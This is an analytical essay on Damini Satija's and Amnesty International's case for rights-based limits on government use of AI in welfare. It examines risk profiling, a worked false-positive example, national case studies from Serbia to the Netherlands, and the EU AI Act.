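# Damini Satija's case for rights-based limits on government use of AI

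## Satija's work and how governments automate welfare

Damini Satija is a technology policy specialist who has directed Amnesty Tech, the technology programme of the human rights organisation Amnesty International. Her work focuses on how governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in their benefits systems. She argues that they use it to cut costs and to watch the poor, and that human rights law already limits such uses. She thinks states should ban some uses outright, and that AI policy should start from harms that researchers have already documented.

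Before joining Amnesty, Satija was a senior policy adviser at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an expert body advising the UK government, according to *News & Commentary written by Damini Satija*, her undated author page at the American Civil Liberties Union. She was also the UK's policy expert on the AI and human rights committee of the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. She then joined Amnesty to set up its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which investigates AI in welfare and has a team of seven, according to Amnesty International USA. She later became interim director of the wider Amnesty Tech team, about 30 people who also work on spyware, surveillance and social media companies. She was its director by February 2025, when Amnesty International (2025) issued her statement on the Paris AI summit. The most recent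 source to confirm that she holds the post is Amnesty International UK's *New Amnesty toolkit arms activists to hold states and tech giants accountable*, from December 2025. Likhita Banerji now heads the Lab, according to Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026).

Satija has published little under her own name. The longest source is a two-part podcast interview from 2023 that she shared with Matt Mahmoudi, an Amnesty researcher who works mostly on facial recognition and policing. The first part is MIT Sloan Management Review's *Protecting Society From AI Harms*. She also wrote a 2025 opinion article with Banerji and has made a handful of press statements. Most of the evidence and nearly all of the legal argument come from long reports that Amnesty issues in its own name.

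Satija's position differs in places from those reports, so they shouldn't be read as her words. One of the podcast's hosts asked her why part of the solution couldn't be technical. Satija replied that methods for removing bias exist, and that solving bias in the narrow technical sense was "very possible". But she objected that officials could still use the corrected tool in discriminatory ways, and that it would still consume large amounts of personal data. Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), by contrast, quotes Alexander Laufer, a researcher at Amnesty's Dutch section, who holds that nobody can design a neutral algorithm of this kind. Someone could accept Satija's claim that technical repair is not enough while rejecting Laufer's claim that it is impossible.

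Satija's 2023 position on bans also differs from Amnesty's 2026 position. The first safeguard she endorsed was asking whether a given context needs automation, and an agency could honestly answer yes. Amnesty favors a prohibition across law enforcement, social security and migration, which it calls high-stakes contexts. Satija's view may well have changed since the interview. It was Mahmoudi, not Satija, who argued on the podcast that states often spend more keeping failed software running than they would have spent on extra social workers.

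### How a benefits agency scores claimants

A digital welfare state is a benefits system in which software helps decide who is eligible, how much they get and whom the agency investigates. Governments usually present this automation as a neutral administrative change that widens coverage, improves targeting and reduces fraud. Much of the software does routine work. A means test compares a household's income or wealth with a threshold, and a computer can do that as well as a clerk. Where officials lack good income records, they may use a proxy means test, which Amnesty International's *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (2024) describes as ranking households by visible signs of wealth, such as the type of housing or whether the family owns a refrigerator.

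Most of the dispute, though, is about how governments choose whom to investigate. The usual method is risk profiling, or estimating how likely a person or group is to break a rule.

The agency first combines what claimants have reported about their income, household and address with data that other public bodies hold, such as tax or residence records. The result is one row of characteristics per claimant.

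The agency then needs a way to turn each row into a score. Staff can write rules by hand, assigning points for characteristics such as a recent change of address or a partner registered elsewhere. Or they can train a model on old cases in which investigators recorded an outcome. The model learns which combinations of characteristics tended to accompany a recorded offence, and scores new claimants by how closely they match those combinations. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) counts both methods as risk profiling. Trained models have an extra weakness because the old records may not contain what the agency thinks they contain. For example, if caseworkers filed honest mistakes and deliberate fraud under the same heading, the model learns to find people who make mistakes on forms.

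Finally, the agency ranks everyone by score, picks a cut-off, and sends the cases above it to investigators. The cut-off is a policy choice, and often it will reflect how many investigators the agency has. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. The investigators' findings may then go back into the training data. If the agency has been checking one group more heavily, it will have found more violations there, and the next model will score that group even higher.

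In most such systems a person makes the final decision, so officials call them semi-automated. How much protection this gives depends on how that person uses the score. Satija gives the example of a tool that social workers in San Francisco used when allocating public housing. Its developers meant it to inform conversations about a client's needs, but social workers ended up using its output to make yes-or-no decisions. She described this as a bad, or at least unintended, use of a tool that nobody had built to do harm. One common cause of such use is what researchers call automation bias, in which people trust a system so much that they set aside other information, including their own judgement.

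Risk profiling scores a claimant using evidence about people who resemble them, but other automated checks use evidence about the claimant directly, such as wages that an employer reported and the claimant left off the form. Amnesty International accepts that an agency may act on such a discrepancy, provided officials also test whether these checks fall disproportionately on marginalised groups.

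Credit card fraud detection, where automation has a good reputation, is a poor comparison for a related reason. A bank compares a purchase with the same cardholder's normal spending. A benefits agency has no such personal baseline, so it tends to compare a household with the population's norm, which makes an unusual living arrangement look like a warning sign. Sometimes it is one, but often the family just lives differently from most.

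### An invented example

The numbers below are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any real system that looks for something rare.

An agency pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 1%, or 1,000, are committing fraud. Its model flags 80% of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest claimants. That sounds like a good model. It flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudsters. It also flags 5% of 99,000 honest people, which is 4,950. These 4,950 are false positives, people flagged as likely rule-breakers who have broken no rule. So the share of flagged people who are guilty is

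$$\frac{0.80 \times 1{,}000}{0.80 \times 1{,}000 + 0.05 \times 99{,}000} = \frac{800}{5{,}750} \approx 14\%.$$

About six in seven people the investigators open a file on are innocent, even though the model isn't malfunctioning. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among fraudsters.

Headline accuracy hides this completely. The model classifies 94,850 of 100,000 people correctly, about 95%. A program that flagged nobody would score 99%.

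If a minority makes up a tenth of the honest claimants, or 9,900 people, and the model wrongly flags 15% of them, that group accounts for 1,485 false positives, 30% of the total. The rate for the other honest claimants is just under 4%. The overall error rate is still 5%, so an agency that publishes only that figure doesn't show the public who is being wrongly flagged.

The case for using the model anyway is strong on its own terms. Investigators have limited time, and the obvious alternative is to pick people at random:

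| | Model | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 5,750 | 5,750 |
| Frauds found | 800 | about 58 |
| Honest people checked | 4,950 | about 5,692 |
| Honest minority members checked | 1,485 | about 569 |

With the same number of checks, the agency finds nearly fourteen times as much fraud using the model as it would by selecting claimants at random, and it checks fewer honest people. It would have to check 80,000 claimants at random to find as much fraud. An administrator looking at the first three rows could reasonably ask what is wrong with using the model.

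The complaint concerns the last row of the table and also how claimants are treated, which the table leaves out. Unlike someone picked at random, a flagged claimant is treated as a suspect from the start. Whether that matters much depends on what the agency does next. If it asks for a payslip, most people won't mind. If it stops payments until claimants prove their innocence, 4,950 honest people may miss their rent.

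### The rights involved and the test for unequal treatment

Satija uses human rights law to judge when that harm is unacceptable. In the toolkit release quoted by Amnesty International UK, she said that public-sector AI systems can lead to mass surveillance, damage to the right to social protection, and discrimination, among other things. Her argument relies mainly on four rights.

Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty, recognizes the right to social security. States that have ratified it must provide support that is adequate in amount and duration, and must secure at least a minimum essential level of benefits for everyone. Under the treaty, a state that wrongly stops a payment is withholding something it owes. The United States has not ratified the treaty and is not bound by it.

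Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy by forbidding arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's private life, family and home. Merging records engages this right before anyone has computed a score, and it does so for all 100,000 claimants, including the 94,250 the model never flags.

Under Article 2 of the same covenant, an effective remedy means that someone whose rights the state has violated can have the violation put right. In welfare, this means redress, a person's means of challenging a decision, having it corrected and receiving compensation. People will struggle to challenge a score they don't know exists. Correction can also come too late. Satija pointed out in the interview that a person who loses benefits may be unable to pay rent or buy food, and that switching off the algorithm does not undo this.

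Non-discrimination law does not forbid all unequal treatment. Direct discrimination is an explicit and unjustified distinction on a prohibited ground such as race, sex or religion. A rule that adds risk points for foreign nationality is an example. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule looks neutral but burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A model can discriminate indirectly even if it has no data on ethnicity. Amnesty International notes that this can happen even when no single variable tracks ethnicity closely, because the variables may do so in combination. The list of prohibited grounds is open-ended, and human rights bodies have interpreted it to include social and economic status.

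Amnesty shares these priorities with the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which named equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and effective remedy as the principles fundamental to protecting human rights from AI, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

Once someone shows that the state treats similar people differently on a prohibited ground, the state has to justify the difference. The standard test comes from the European Court of Human Rights, and other regional courts have adopted versions of it. First, the state must have a legitimate aim. Second, the measure must be necessary, meaning that it can achieve the aim and that no less discriminatory measure could. Third, the measure must be proportionate, meaning that the aim is important enough to outweigh the harm to the people affected and their community.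 Some justifications routinely fail. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the civil and political covenant, has rejected mere administrative inconvenience, and the European court has rejected stereotypes.

For the invented agency, preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, as Amnesty agrees. The model is plausibly capable of serving that aim, and the comparison with random selection supports this. Amnesty International dismisses the comparison as "shallow and unreliable" because better detection does not by itself mean less fraud. That seems too quick, because the comparison is relevant evidence, though not enough on its own, since random selection is only one alternative. If the agency could drop a few variables, bring the minority's error rate down to everyone else's and still find 750 frauds, its existing model would seem hard to call necessary. The same is true if matching declared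 income against employers' records would find most of these frauds. Proportionality depends on facts that error rates don't include, above all whether a flag leads to a letter or to a frozen payment.

How closely a court examines a discrimination claim depends on the ground. For what lawyers call suspect grounds, such as race or sex, the European court demands "very weighty reasons", and for race or ethnicity it applies that standard as strictly as possible. The agency in the example therefore has an argument to make if the minority are people who moved house recently, but it will probably lose if they are an ethnic group.

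## The claim that automated welfare serves austerity and surveillance

A few days before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Satija and Banerji published an opinion article on the website Tech Policy Press. Banerji and Satija (2025), in *AI as Double Speak for Austerity*, argue that governments are experimenting with AI in public services while making deep cuts to housing, education and healthcare, and are presenting the result as efficiency. Satija had made much of the same case in her 2023 interview. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that people had called public-sector algorithms "austerity machines", a phrase she was repeating rather than coining. She expected the economic shocks that followed the pandemic to make them more common. Put together, the article and the interview give an argument with four premises:

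1. Governments adopt AI in public services alongside austerity, the policy of cutting public spending.
2. They often design the tools to find fraudulent claimants, so the tools punish people.
3. The tools need large stores of personal data, so they also watch people.
4. The burden falls mainly on people who are already disadvantaged, such as those on low incomes, migrants and people with disabilities.

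Banerji and Satija conclude that governments should immediately roll back any system that researchers have already shown to exclude people.

Most of this argument was in a 2019 report by Philip Alston, then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty. Access Now's *United Nations* (2019), a joint statement by seven rights groups including Amnesty, calls his report the first global UN survey of digital welfare systems. Alston wrote that digitisation had come with "deep reductions in the overall welfare budget", fewer beneficiaries and stronger sanctions. He also found that agencies often went digital without meaningful transparency, and sometimes without a legal basis. Since then, Satija and her colleagues have mostly added evidence from particular countries.

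### Serbia's Social Card registry

Serbia's Social Card law, which took effect in March 2022, created a central registry that pulls records on claimants and their relatives from the interior ministry, the tax authority, the pension fund, the employment service and the housing records office. The software compares these records with the eligibility rules rather than profiling claimants by risk. When it finds a mismatch, such as income above the limit, it sends a notice, coloured red, yellow or green by urgency, to a local social worker, who then investigates.

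The law treats the registry's data as authoritative. A claimant who disputes an entry has to get it corrected at the office that holds the original record, and has fifteen days to appeal. Anyone who misses the deadline must wait three months to reapply.

For Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023), researchers interviewed 21 people who had lost support under the new law, 15 of them Roma, and read the files of five people who were appealing. The researchers also spoke to social workers and officials. Because the government declined to publish full documentation of the registry, the researchers pieced together how it works from tender documents, training materials and letters from the labour ministry.

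One interviewee, whom Amnesty calls Mirjana, lost her daughter in February 2023. A charity paid 20,000 dinars (about €170) into her account for the funeral, the registry counted it as income, and her benefits stopped. She won on her second appeal, in November. Jelena had earned 6,000 dinars over four days of work, but the tax records credited her with 150,000. She brought proof, but staff told her they couldn't do anything because the computer said so. Other families lost support over cars they had sold for scrap years before, because the dealers had never transferred the titles.

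The ministry rejected the findings. It denied that the registry involved any automation, said social workers had full autonomy, and described its income data as "100% accurate". It blamed Mirjana's case on a social worker's mistake. The denial of automation is hard to accept, since the software picks the cases and ranks them by urgency. Social workers may formally be free to overrule it, but claimants most often reported being told that the new system in Belgrade had decided.

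RFE/RL quoted Satija as saying that the registry's effects confirmed that automation "can exacerbate inequality, entrench or scale discrimination". Amnesty's 21 interviews are enough to support the claim that this can happen, but they can't show how often the registry gets things wrong, because Amnesty only interviewed recipients who had lost support.

Amnesty's other main piece of evidence is that Serbia had 35,000 fewer recipients in August 2023 than when the law took effect. The obvious objection is that the number was already falling. A11 Initiative's *Two years of the Social Card Law*, by the Serbian rights group that is challenging the law in the Constitutional Court, gives a longer series:

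| Date | Recipients | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 244,160 | |
| 2019 | 226,897 | −17,263 |
| February 2022 | 211,266 | −15,631 |
| End of 2022 | 182,773 | −28,493 |
| February 2024 | 168,307 | −14,466 |

The rolls shrank by roughly 8,000 to 11,000 people a year before the law, and by more than 28,000 in the ten months after it took effect. If the old trend had continued, 11,000 to 15,000 of Amnesty's 35,000 would have come off the rolls anyway, leaving about 20,000 to explain. The timing suggests that the registry was responsible, though it doesn't prove it caused all of these removals.

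It also doesn't show that the state was wrong to remove them. China-CEE Institute's *Weekly Briefing, Vol. 71. No. 1 (RS) March 2024* (2024) quotes a defence of the registry, which is that social workers can now see property a claimant owns anywhere in Serbia, when previously they could check only the places where the person was born and lived. Some of the missing 20,000 probably did own things that made them ineligible. The ministry could say how many people lost support after a notice, but it did not give Amnesty that figure.

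### Denmark's fraud models

Denmark does not fit the austerity premise well, because the state spends 26% of GDP on welfare. It fits the premises about fraud and surveillance much better.

The Danish agency Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) paid about 241 billion kroner (€32 billion) to 2.4 million people in 2021. A company called ATP runs its operations. A joint data unit merges public registers on claimants and the people they live with, covering residence, citizenship, family, housing, work, tax, health and education. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) reports that, as of 2019, about 60 models searched this data for likely fraud. People with high scores go on a list for investigators.

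One model, Really Single, predicts whether a claimant who receives a supplement for single people lives alone. A measure in the design documents shows that scores for unusual housing and residence strongly affect the prediction. A married couple who live apart because of a disability would count as unusual in such a model, as would three generations sharing a flat. Another model, Model Abroad, scores the strength of a person's ties to other countries. UDK worries that some recipients have moved abroad without reporting it, and uses the scores to prioritise people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

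The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How We Did It* describes how Amnesty studied the system between May 2022 and April 2024. The team started from documents the newsroom Lighthouse Reports had obtained, carried out 34 interviews, held two focus groups with a disability organisation, and filed freedom of information requests. UDK released redacted documents but refused a joint audit. It said the data was too sensitive and that details of the models would help fraudsters. When Amnesty asked for the demographics of people the models had flagged, UDK replied that it didn't hold that data and that it overwrites its high-risk classifications. In the end Amnesty saw parts of four models, according to Amnesty International UK's *Denmark*.

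Amnesty therefore has some information about the models' inputs but very little about whom they flag. Its report mostly says that the system "risks" discriminating. Banerji and Satija drop that word and write that the system particularly affects disabled people, migrants and others, which is more than the Danish evidence supports. Amnesty has better support for its claim that Model Abroad discriminates directly by nationality, because one can judge that from the design without outcome data. UDK, for its part, can't show that its models treat groups evenly if it keeps no record of whom it flagged.

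UDK says its controls are lawful and proportionate and have a clear purpose, and that using citizenship as an input doesn't count as processing sensitive data. It also rejects Amnesty's suggestion that the system is a kind of social scoring that EU law prohibits.

The surveillance premise holds up well in both countries. Denmark merges data on household members who may have claimed nothing. Serbia's law allows the registry to process data on a claimant's former partner, and the registry keeps files for ten years on people who lose support. But some of the distress that Danes described comes from practices that agencies had before they used algorithms. One interviewee compared being under investigation to "sitting at the end of the gun", and disabled people spoke of constant questioning by caseworkers.

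### France, Sweden and the United Kingdom

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, has scored recipients between zero and one since 2010 to find likely overpayments. About 32 million people live in households that receive its benefits. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the code in 2023 and found that low income, unemployment, or working while disabled raised a person's score. Amnesty International says it and 14 partners asked France's highest administrative court in October 2024 to stop the system. CNAF published its current code in January 2026, while the case was still before the court. By then the claimants had submitted an internal CNAF study from 2025 that recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

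In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that the Social Insurance Agency's fraud model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. The data protection authority opened an investigation, and the agency has since shut the model down. The Swedish and French cases best support the premise about who bears the burden, because the evidence there covers the models' effects as well as their inputs.

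Banerji and Satija mention the British government's plans for AI but not its benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The DWP has committed millions of pounds to AI projects, including fraud detection, and releases very little information about them. Quinn reports in *Civil Liberties Groups Slam UK Gov’s Welfare Automation* that the privacy group Big Brother Watch found DWP algorithms had profiled about a million people in one year, with disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness. In May 2026 the DWP's privacy notice still listed profiling as a way to detect fraud and error.

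### Do budget cuts drive the automation?

Alston wrote that cuts had "accompanied" digitisation, and Banerji and Satija write that the two go "hand in hand". Neither phrase means that one causes the other, though the words "double speak" in the title of the 2025 article suggest that Banerji and Satija think so. But a government short of money may cut benefits and buy software for the same reason, without either decision leading to the other. The article's opening examples are Britain's AI plans and Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project led by private companies, but Banerji and Satija connect neither to a particular cut. Denmark automated heavily while remaining generous. Serbia's assistance was meagre long before the registry, at about €97 a month per person, but that doesn't show that Serbia cut it.

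It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the wish to save money shapes what the software checks for. If a Serbian claimant earns extra one month, the registry quickly notifies a social worker. If the claimant loses the benefit and earns nothing the next month, the registry doesn't restore it, and the claimant has to reapply. The ministry says data protection law bars it from processing the data of people who have left the system unless they request it. Amnesty admits it doesn't know whether officials intended this asymmetry.

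The same registry is also the best documented counterexample. In the registry's first year, the ministry counted 106,838 cases in which it told existing recipients that they could claim additional support, such as child benefit or free childcare. The registry also spared many applicants from going to several government offices to collect paperwork. So Amnesty overstates its case when it claims, in a chapter heading of its report, that the system tracks only changes that can cost people their assistance.

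These notices, however, went to people already receiving support. Around 250,000 Serbians live in poverty outside the social assistance system, and the registry isn't used to find them, though in principle it could be. In 2017 the minister responsible praised the Danish model because it let the authorities recognise people in need automatically. Satija said in the interview that she believes these technologies could lift people out of disadvantage, but that the people who would benefit have little say in what gets built.

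The premise about fraud is also too broad. Satija's "often" is fair for the systems that Amnesty investigates, but Amnesty picks systems that look harmful. Most automated welfare is probably more routine. A British minister said that the DWP had used 58 automated technologies to process nearly 50 million claims, far more than the million people it profiled. Looking for fraud isn't punitive in itself. Preventing it is a legitimate aim, and Amnesty accepts that reducing administrative costs may be one too. The Serbian system was punitive because people like Mirjana lost their income first and had to prove their entitlement afterwards.

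### Why removing bias isn't enough

Satija told MIT Sloan Management Review that she doubts purely technical fixes partly because a tool carries out the policy around it. If an immigration authority works in a climate hostile to immigrants, its software will put hostile policies into practice, however well the engineers have balanced the error rates.

In Serbia, for example, Katarina's family received 24,000 dinars a month until her husband made about 15,000 from selling scrap metal. The registry picked up the income and the family lost its support. The law had penalised recipients for such earnings for years, but social workers used to overlook small sums until the registry ended that discretion. The data was correct, so better software would enforce the same harsh rule even more reliably.

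One could reply that the rule is then at fault and Serbia should change it. That seems right, and Amnesty asks for this too. The old discretion could also be unfair. A social worker who ignored one family's scrap money might not ignore another's, and Roma families may not have got the benefit of the doubt as often as everyone else.

People also misuse tools. The social workers in San Francisco who let a housing tool decide cases could have misused an unbiased score just as easily. Shervin Khodabandeh, one of the podcast's hosts, wondered whether extra prompts or data could make it almost impossible for staff to rely on the tool in this way. Satija replied by talking about whether automation is needed at all and whose voices count in that decision. She didn't really take up his suggestion, which deserves an answer. A form that made staff write down their own reasons before refusing someone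 might help quite a lot, though it would help less in Serbia, where staff apparently believed they weren't allowed to disagree.

Satija's remaining reason is that losing a benefit does lasting harm. Mirjana won her appeal but still went months without state support. Any wrong decision to cut off a benefit can do this harm, including a clerk's. The harm is a reason to keep paying people until someone has checked the flag, which an agency can do with or without software.

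Satija is right that debiasing alone won't fix these systems, but her reasons don't rule out fixing them with a combination of better software, fairer rules and slower sanctions.

### Overworked caseworkers and the evidence on savings

Sam Ransbotham, the other host, objected that an imperfect tool might still do better than exhausted people. His mother was a social worker in foster care, which he described as badly understaffed and overworked. This is probably the objection administrators would press hardest. Testing it would require comparing the errors of software and caseworkers on the same cases, and neither the Serbian interviews nor the redacted Danish documents make that possible. If the Serbian ministry is right that a social worker misjudged Mirjana's funeral money, that mistake is the sort of human error Ransbotham had in mind.

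Mahmoudi answered him by arguing that failed software can cost more than extra social workers. He based this on a programme studied by Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, and added that governments also end up paying for lawsuits. He gave no figures, but some big failures partly support his argument. In Australia, a royal commission found in 2023 that the automated Robodebt scheme had wrongly accused about 400,000 claimants of misreporting their income, and the Dutch state had to compensate families after its childcare benefits scandal. However, systems that work well don't lead to royal commissions, so these cases are weak evidence of what automation usually costs.

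The evidence for savings is thin as well. The British minister claimed that the DWP's 58 technologies had saved more than three million staff hours. That is roughly four minutes per claim, or nearly 1,900 full-time jobs if the figure covers one year and each job is 1,600 hours. Savings on that scale would matter to an overstretched agency, but they aren't net savings, because the technology costs money to build and run. The figure also concerns the processing of claims, not the detection of fraud. The Danish government said in 2012 that creating UDK would cut administrative costs by 35%. That was a forecast, and it covered the centralisation of benefit payments as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the fraud models pay for themselves.

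Amnesty International reports that there is very little published evidence that risk profiling works in practice. An agency could show whether its own system works by publishing what the system cost, how much money it recovered, how much the agency later had to repay, and how many of the people flagged had done nothing wrong.

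## What states owe people, and which uses should be banned

Satija thinks an agency should ask whether it needs to automate at all before it works out how to do so fairly. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that officials should ask this while they are still deciding what problem they have, and that it matters whose account of the problem they hear. Policymakers, technology companies and funders usually get a say, but the people the software will assess usually don't. She called hearing from those people an "intangible" but very important safeguard.

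Meaningful consultation is hard to enforce because it is intangible. An agency can consult people and then carry on as planned. Amsterdam's social security department spent five years and hundreds of thousands of euros trying to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. It audited the model for bias and asked welfare recipients for feedback on the design. According to Amnesty International, the pilot was still biased and worked no better than the caseworkers it was meant to replace, so the city dropped it. But the city asked for that feedback after the decision Satija cares about, which is whether to build such a system at all. It could have started by measuring how well its caseworkers were already doing.

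Amnesty International makes the same argument more firmly in its work on India. It says that states should assess a system's effects on human rights before deploying it, and should never deploy it if they can't effectively prevent the harm. An agency that deploys a system owes people transparency, equal treatment and redress.

### Transparency and the failed audit in India

In January 2024 Al Jazeera reported that people in the Indian state of Telangana had lost welfare support after the government introduced a system called Samagra Vedika. The system had reportedly recorded some of them as owning assets, such as cars, that weren't theirs. It relies on entity resolution, working out which records in different databases belong to the same person.

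Matching records to people is difficult because clerks record names, addresses and dates of birth inconsistently. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing every pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. Matching software therefore first groups records that look roughly alike and compares only those. It gives each pair a similarity score, treats pairs above a threshold as the same person, and combines the matches into one profile. If the threshold is too low, the software merges strangers with similar names, and a poor family can appear to own someone else's car. If it is too high, the software misses real duplicates. Amnesty International worries that a government that bought the software to save money will tolerate wrongful merges to catch more duplicates.

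Amnesty spent 2023 trying to audit Samagra Vedika. The software belongs to a private company, Posidex Technologies, and public agencies cited this when they refused requests for the code. India's right to information law lets officials release trade secrets if the public interest is strong enough, but the authority said only that the company had rights over the material. Amnesty then planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general product behind Samagra Vedika, so that it could enter records of invented people and see which ones the software merged, but the price was too high.

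Even a successful audit of EntityMatch would have left a lot uncertain, because Telangana doesn't run that exact version and may use a different threshold. The failed audit is no evidence of how often Samagra Vedika is wrong, but it does show how easily a state can lose the ability to explain its own decisions when it buys software from a company. Amnesty wants governments to give independent auditors free access to the code. That access is easiest to secure before the contract is signed, when the vendor still wants the sale. UDK's worry that disclosure helps fraudsters is a reason not to publish every threshold, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. Claimants need simpler information, so someone who has lost a food subsidy over a car should be told which car and where to report the mistake.

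Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, published in December 2025, collects methods for journalists, charities and community groups to investigate such systems from outside. It recommends reading procurement documents, asking claimants for the letters they received, and sending many freedom of information requests. Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 in the early stages of one series. This advice is useful but a poor substitute for a duty to disclose. Investigations can take years, and Amnesty complains in the toolkit that outsiders have to do this work because regulation is weak.

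### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a model that scored childcare benefit claims for risk. One of its criteria was "non-Dutch nationality", so foreign parents were more likely to face an investigation. Amnesty International concluded that this was direct discrimination on the grounds of race. The model also had a self-learning element that led it to focus on lower-income households.

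The authorities treated many of the parents they investigated as cheats, including some who had only made minor errors or left out a document, and wrongly ordered families to repay money. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families. In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Assessing what families lost beyond that sum has taken years.

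The tax authorities committed two separate wrongs. They used nationality in the model that selected people for investigation, and they ruined families over small mistakes. If they had only removed nationality from the model, they would have ruined a different set of families over the same mistakes. Sending polite letters instead would have ruined far fewer people, but the selection would still have been discriminatory. So neither equal treatment nor redress can substitute for the other. Amnesty's demand that the state carry the burden of proof in fraud cases addresses the harsh enforcement, and it would protect Dutch citizens too.

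### Regulating outcomes instead of technologies

Satija thinks law should name the outcomes to prevent, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, whatever technology causes them. In the second part of her 2023 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, she said that even the EU's AI Act, which she considered very advanced, was too closely tied to "tech hype cycles". Its drafters had promised a law that would keep up with new technology, but when generative AI took off late in the negotiations, she said, policymakers didn't know how to fit it in.

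Australia's Robodebt scheme supports her position because it used rigid business rules and no AI, so a law about AI could have missed it. But most of the outcomes she names were already illegal, which weakens her position. The Netherlands had long been bound by treaties against racial discrimination when its tax authorities put nationality into a risk model. A general prohibition doesn't help much if nobody can see the breach. The duties that expose breaches, such as documenting a model and testing whom it flags, have to apply to some defined set of systems.

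Her criticism of the Act is also only partly fair to the law the EU adopted in 2024. Lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models, which supports her point. But the Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, mostly concern uses. They cover harmful manipulation, some forms of social scoring, using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and emotion recognition at work and in schools, with some exceptions.

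AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits are high-risk under the Act. It permits them but requires risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

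The wording of the Act's ban on social scoring doesn't settle whether it covers the Danish fraud models. Amnesty suggests that it does and may be right, but UDK denies it. The Act bans scoring people on their behaviour or characteristics only if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. On the first condition, UDK has a reasonable answer when it uses housing records to check a housing-related supplement, but a less obvious one if health or education records raise someone's score. The second condition raises the same question of proportionality as human rights law, and the answer depends on facts about flagged people that UDK says it doesn't hold.

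### Red lines and facial recognition

Satija used the phrase "red lines" in the interview while objecting to the habit of weighing the benefits and risks of each new technology. She said people had done this for years with social media and had ended up with enormously powerful corporations. She didn't say which uses her red lines would rule out. In their 2025 article, Banerji and Satija asked governments to curb "the most harmful uses of AI", which could mean a ban or just tighter rules.

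Her objection to weighing is in tension with human rights law, since proportionality is itself a way of weighing. The best way to reconcile them is probably to treat a red line as the result of weighing a whole category of uses once, so that individual agencies can't reargue it.

Amnesty wants a ban on facial recognition used for mass surveillance. But the EU's AI Act bans police from identifying people in real time in public places only with exceptions, for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.

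Mahmoudi gave an argument for a stricter ban that applies even if the tools make no mistakes. Khodabandeh asked him whether he would accept them if they reached that point in ten years. Mahmoudi told MIT Sloan Management Review that this prospect was "terrifying", because police who already target Black neighbourhoods could do so precisely and on a huge scale. A government that had lost public support could also identify everyone who protested against it. He had already described a case in which facial recognition seems to have identified the right person. New York police used it to identify Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, then came to his home without a warrant and harassed him for four hours.

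This reason doesn't depend on error, so better software makes it stronger. It is harder to apply to welfare, because people have a right to protest without the police recording their names but no similar right to hide benefit fraud. Even a fraud model that never accused an innocent person could require the state to merge everyone's records, which a later government could use for something else, such as finding migrants to deport. That risk justifies strict limits on what data agencies combine and keep, but it's less clear that it justifies banning the model.

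### Amnesty's case against risk profiling

Most of Amnesty's case for banning risk profiling depends on error and bias. Amnesty published *Automating Suspicion* in its own name on 11 June 2026, the date given in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*. Alexander Laufer presented it in the press release, which doesn't quote Satija. Her earlier calls for red lines don't show that she accepts this argument or a ban this wide.

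The ban would cover handwritten rules as well as trained models in all three high-stakes contexts, even where a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications from 1965 to 2026, consulted nine academic experts and reviewed earlier investigations in nine countries. It did not investigate any new individual cases. From this it builds the following argument:

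1. Records about people reflect past inequality, so a profile built from them will single out marginalised groups. That is unequal treatment on prohibited grounds, and the state must justify it.
2. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but governments may exaggerate the problem. Consulting firms have put welfare fraud at nearly 5% of spending, while some national auditors estimate 0.2 to 0.4%.
3. Profiling isn't necessary. It relies on correlations that nobody has shown to be causal, there is little evidence that it reduces offending, and less discriminatory methods exist.
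4. The harm to those targeted outweighs whatever benefit remains, so profiling is disproportionate and therefore discriminatory.

Human review doesn't rescue the system, on this view, because the unequal treatment happens when the software selects someone.

The first step is plausible for most profiles, because income, housing and health are all correlated with race and disability. But Amnesty says the problem is inherent, so its claim has to hold for every possible profile. If an agency checked people who hadn't confirmed their address for ten years, the checks might fall slightly more on older people, or not disproportionately on any protected group. Past investigations can't establish the general claim either, because they examined systems that already looked harmful.

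The academic literature gives Amnesty broader support, but again does not show that predicting complex social behaviour is impossible. Amnesty summarises it as showing that such prediction is "extremely difficult, unrealistic or practically unfeasible". In its press release, Amnesty goes further and says that good enough data "does not and will never exist".

### Does beating random selection count?

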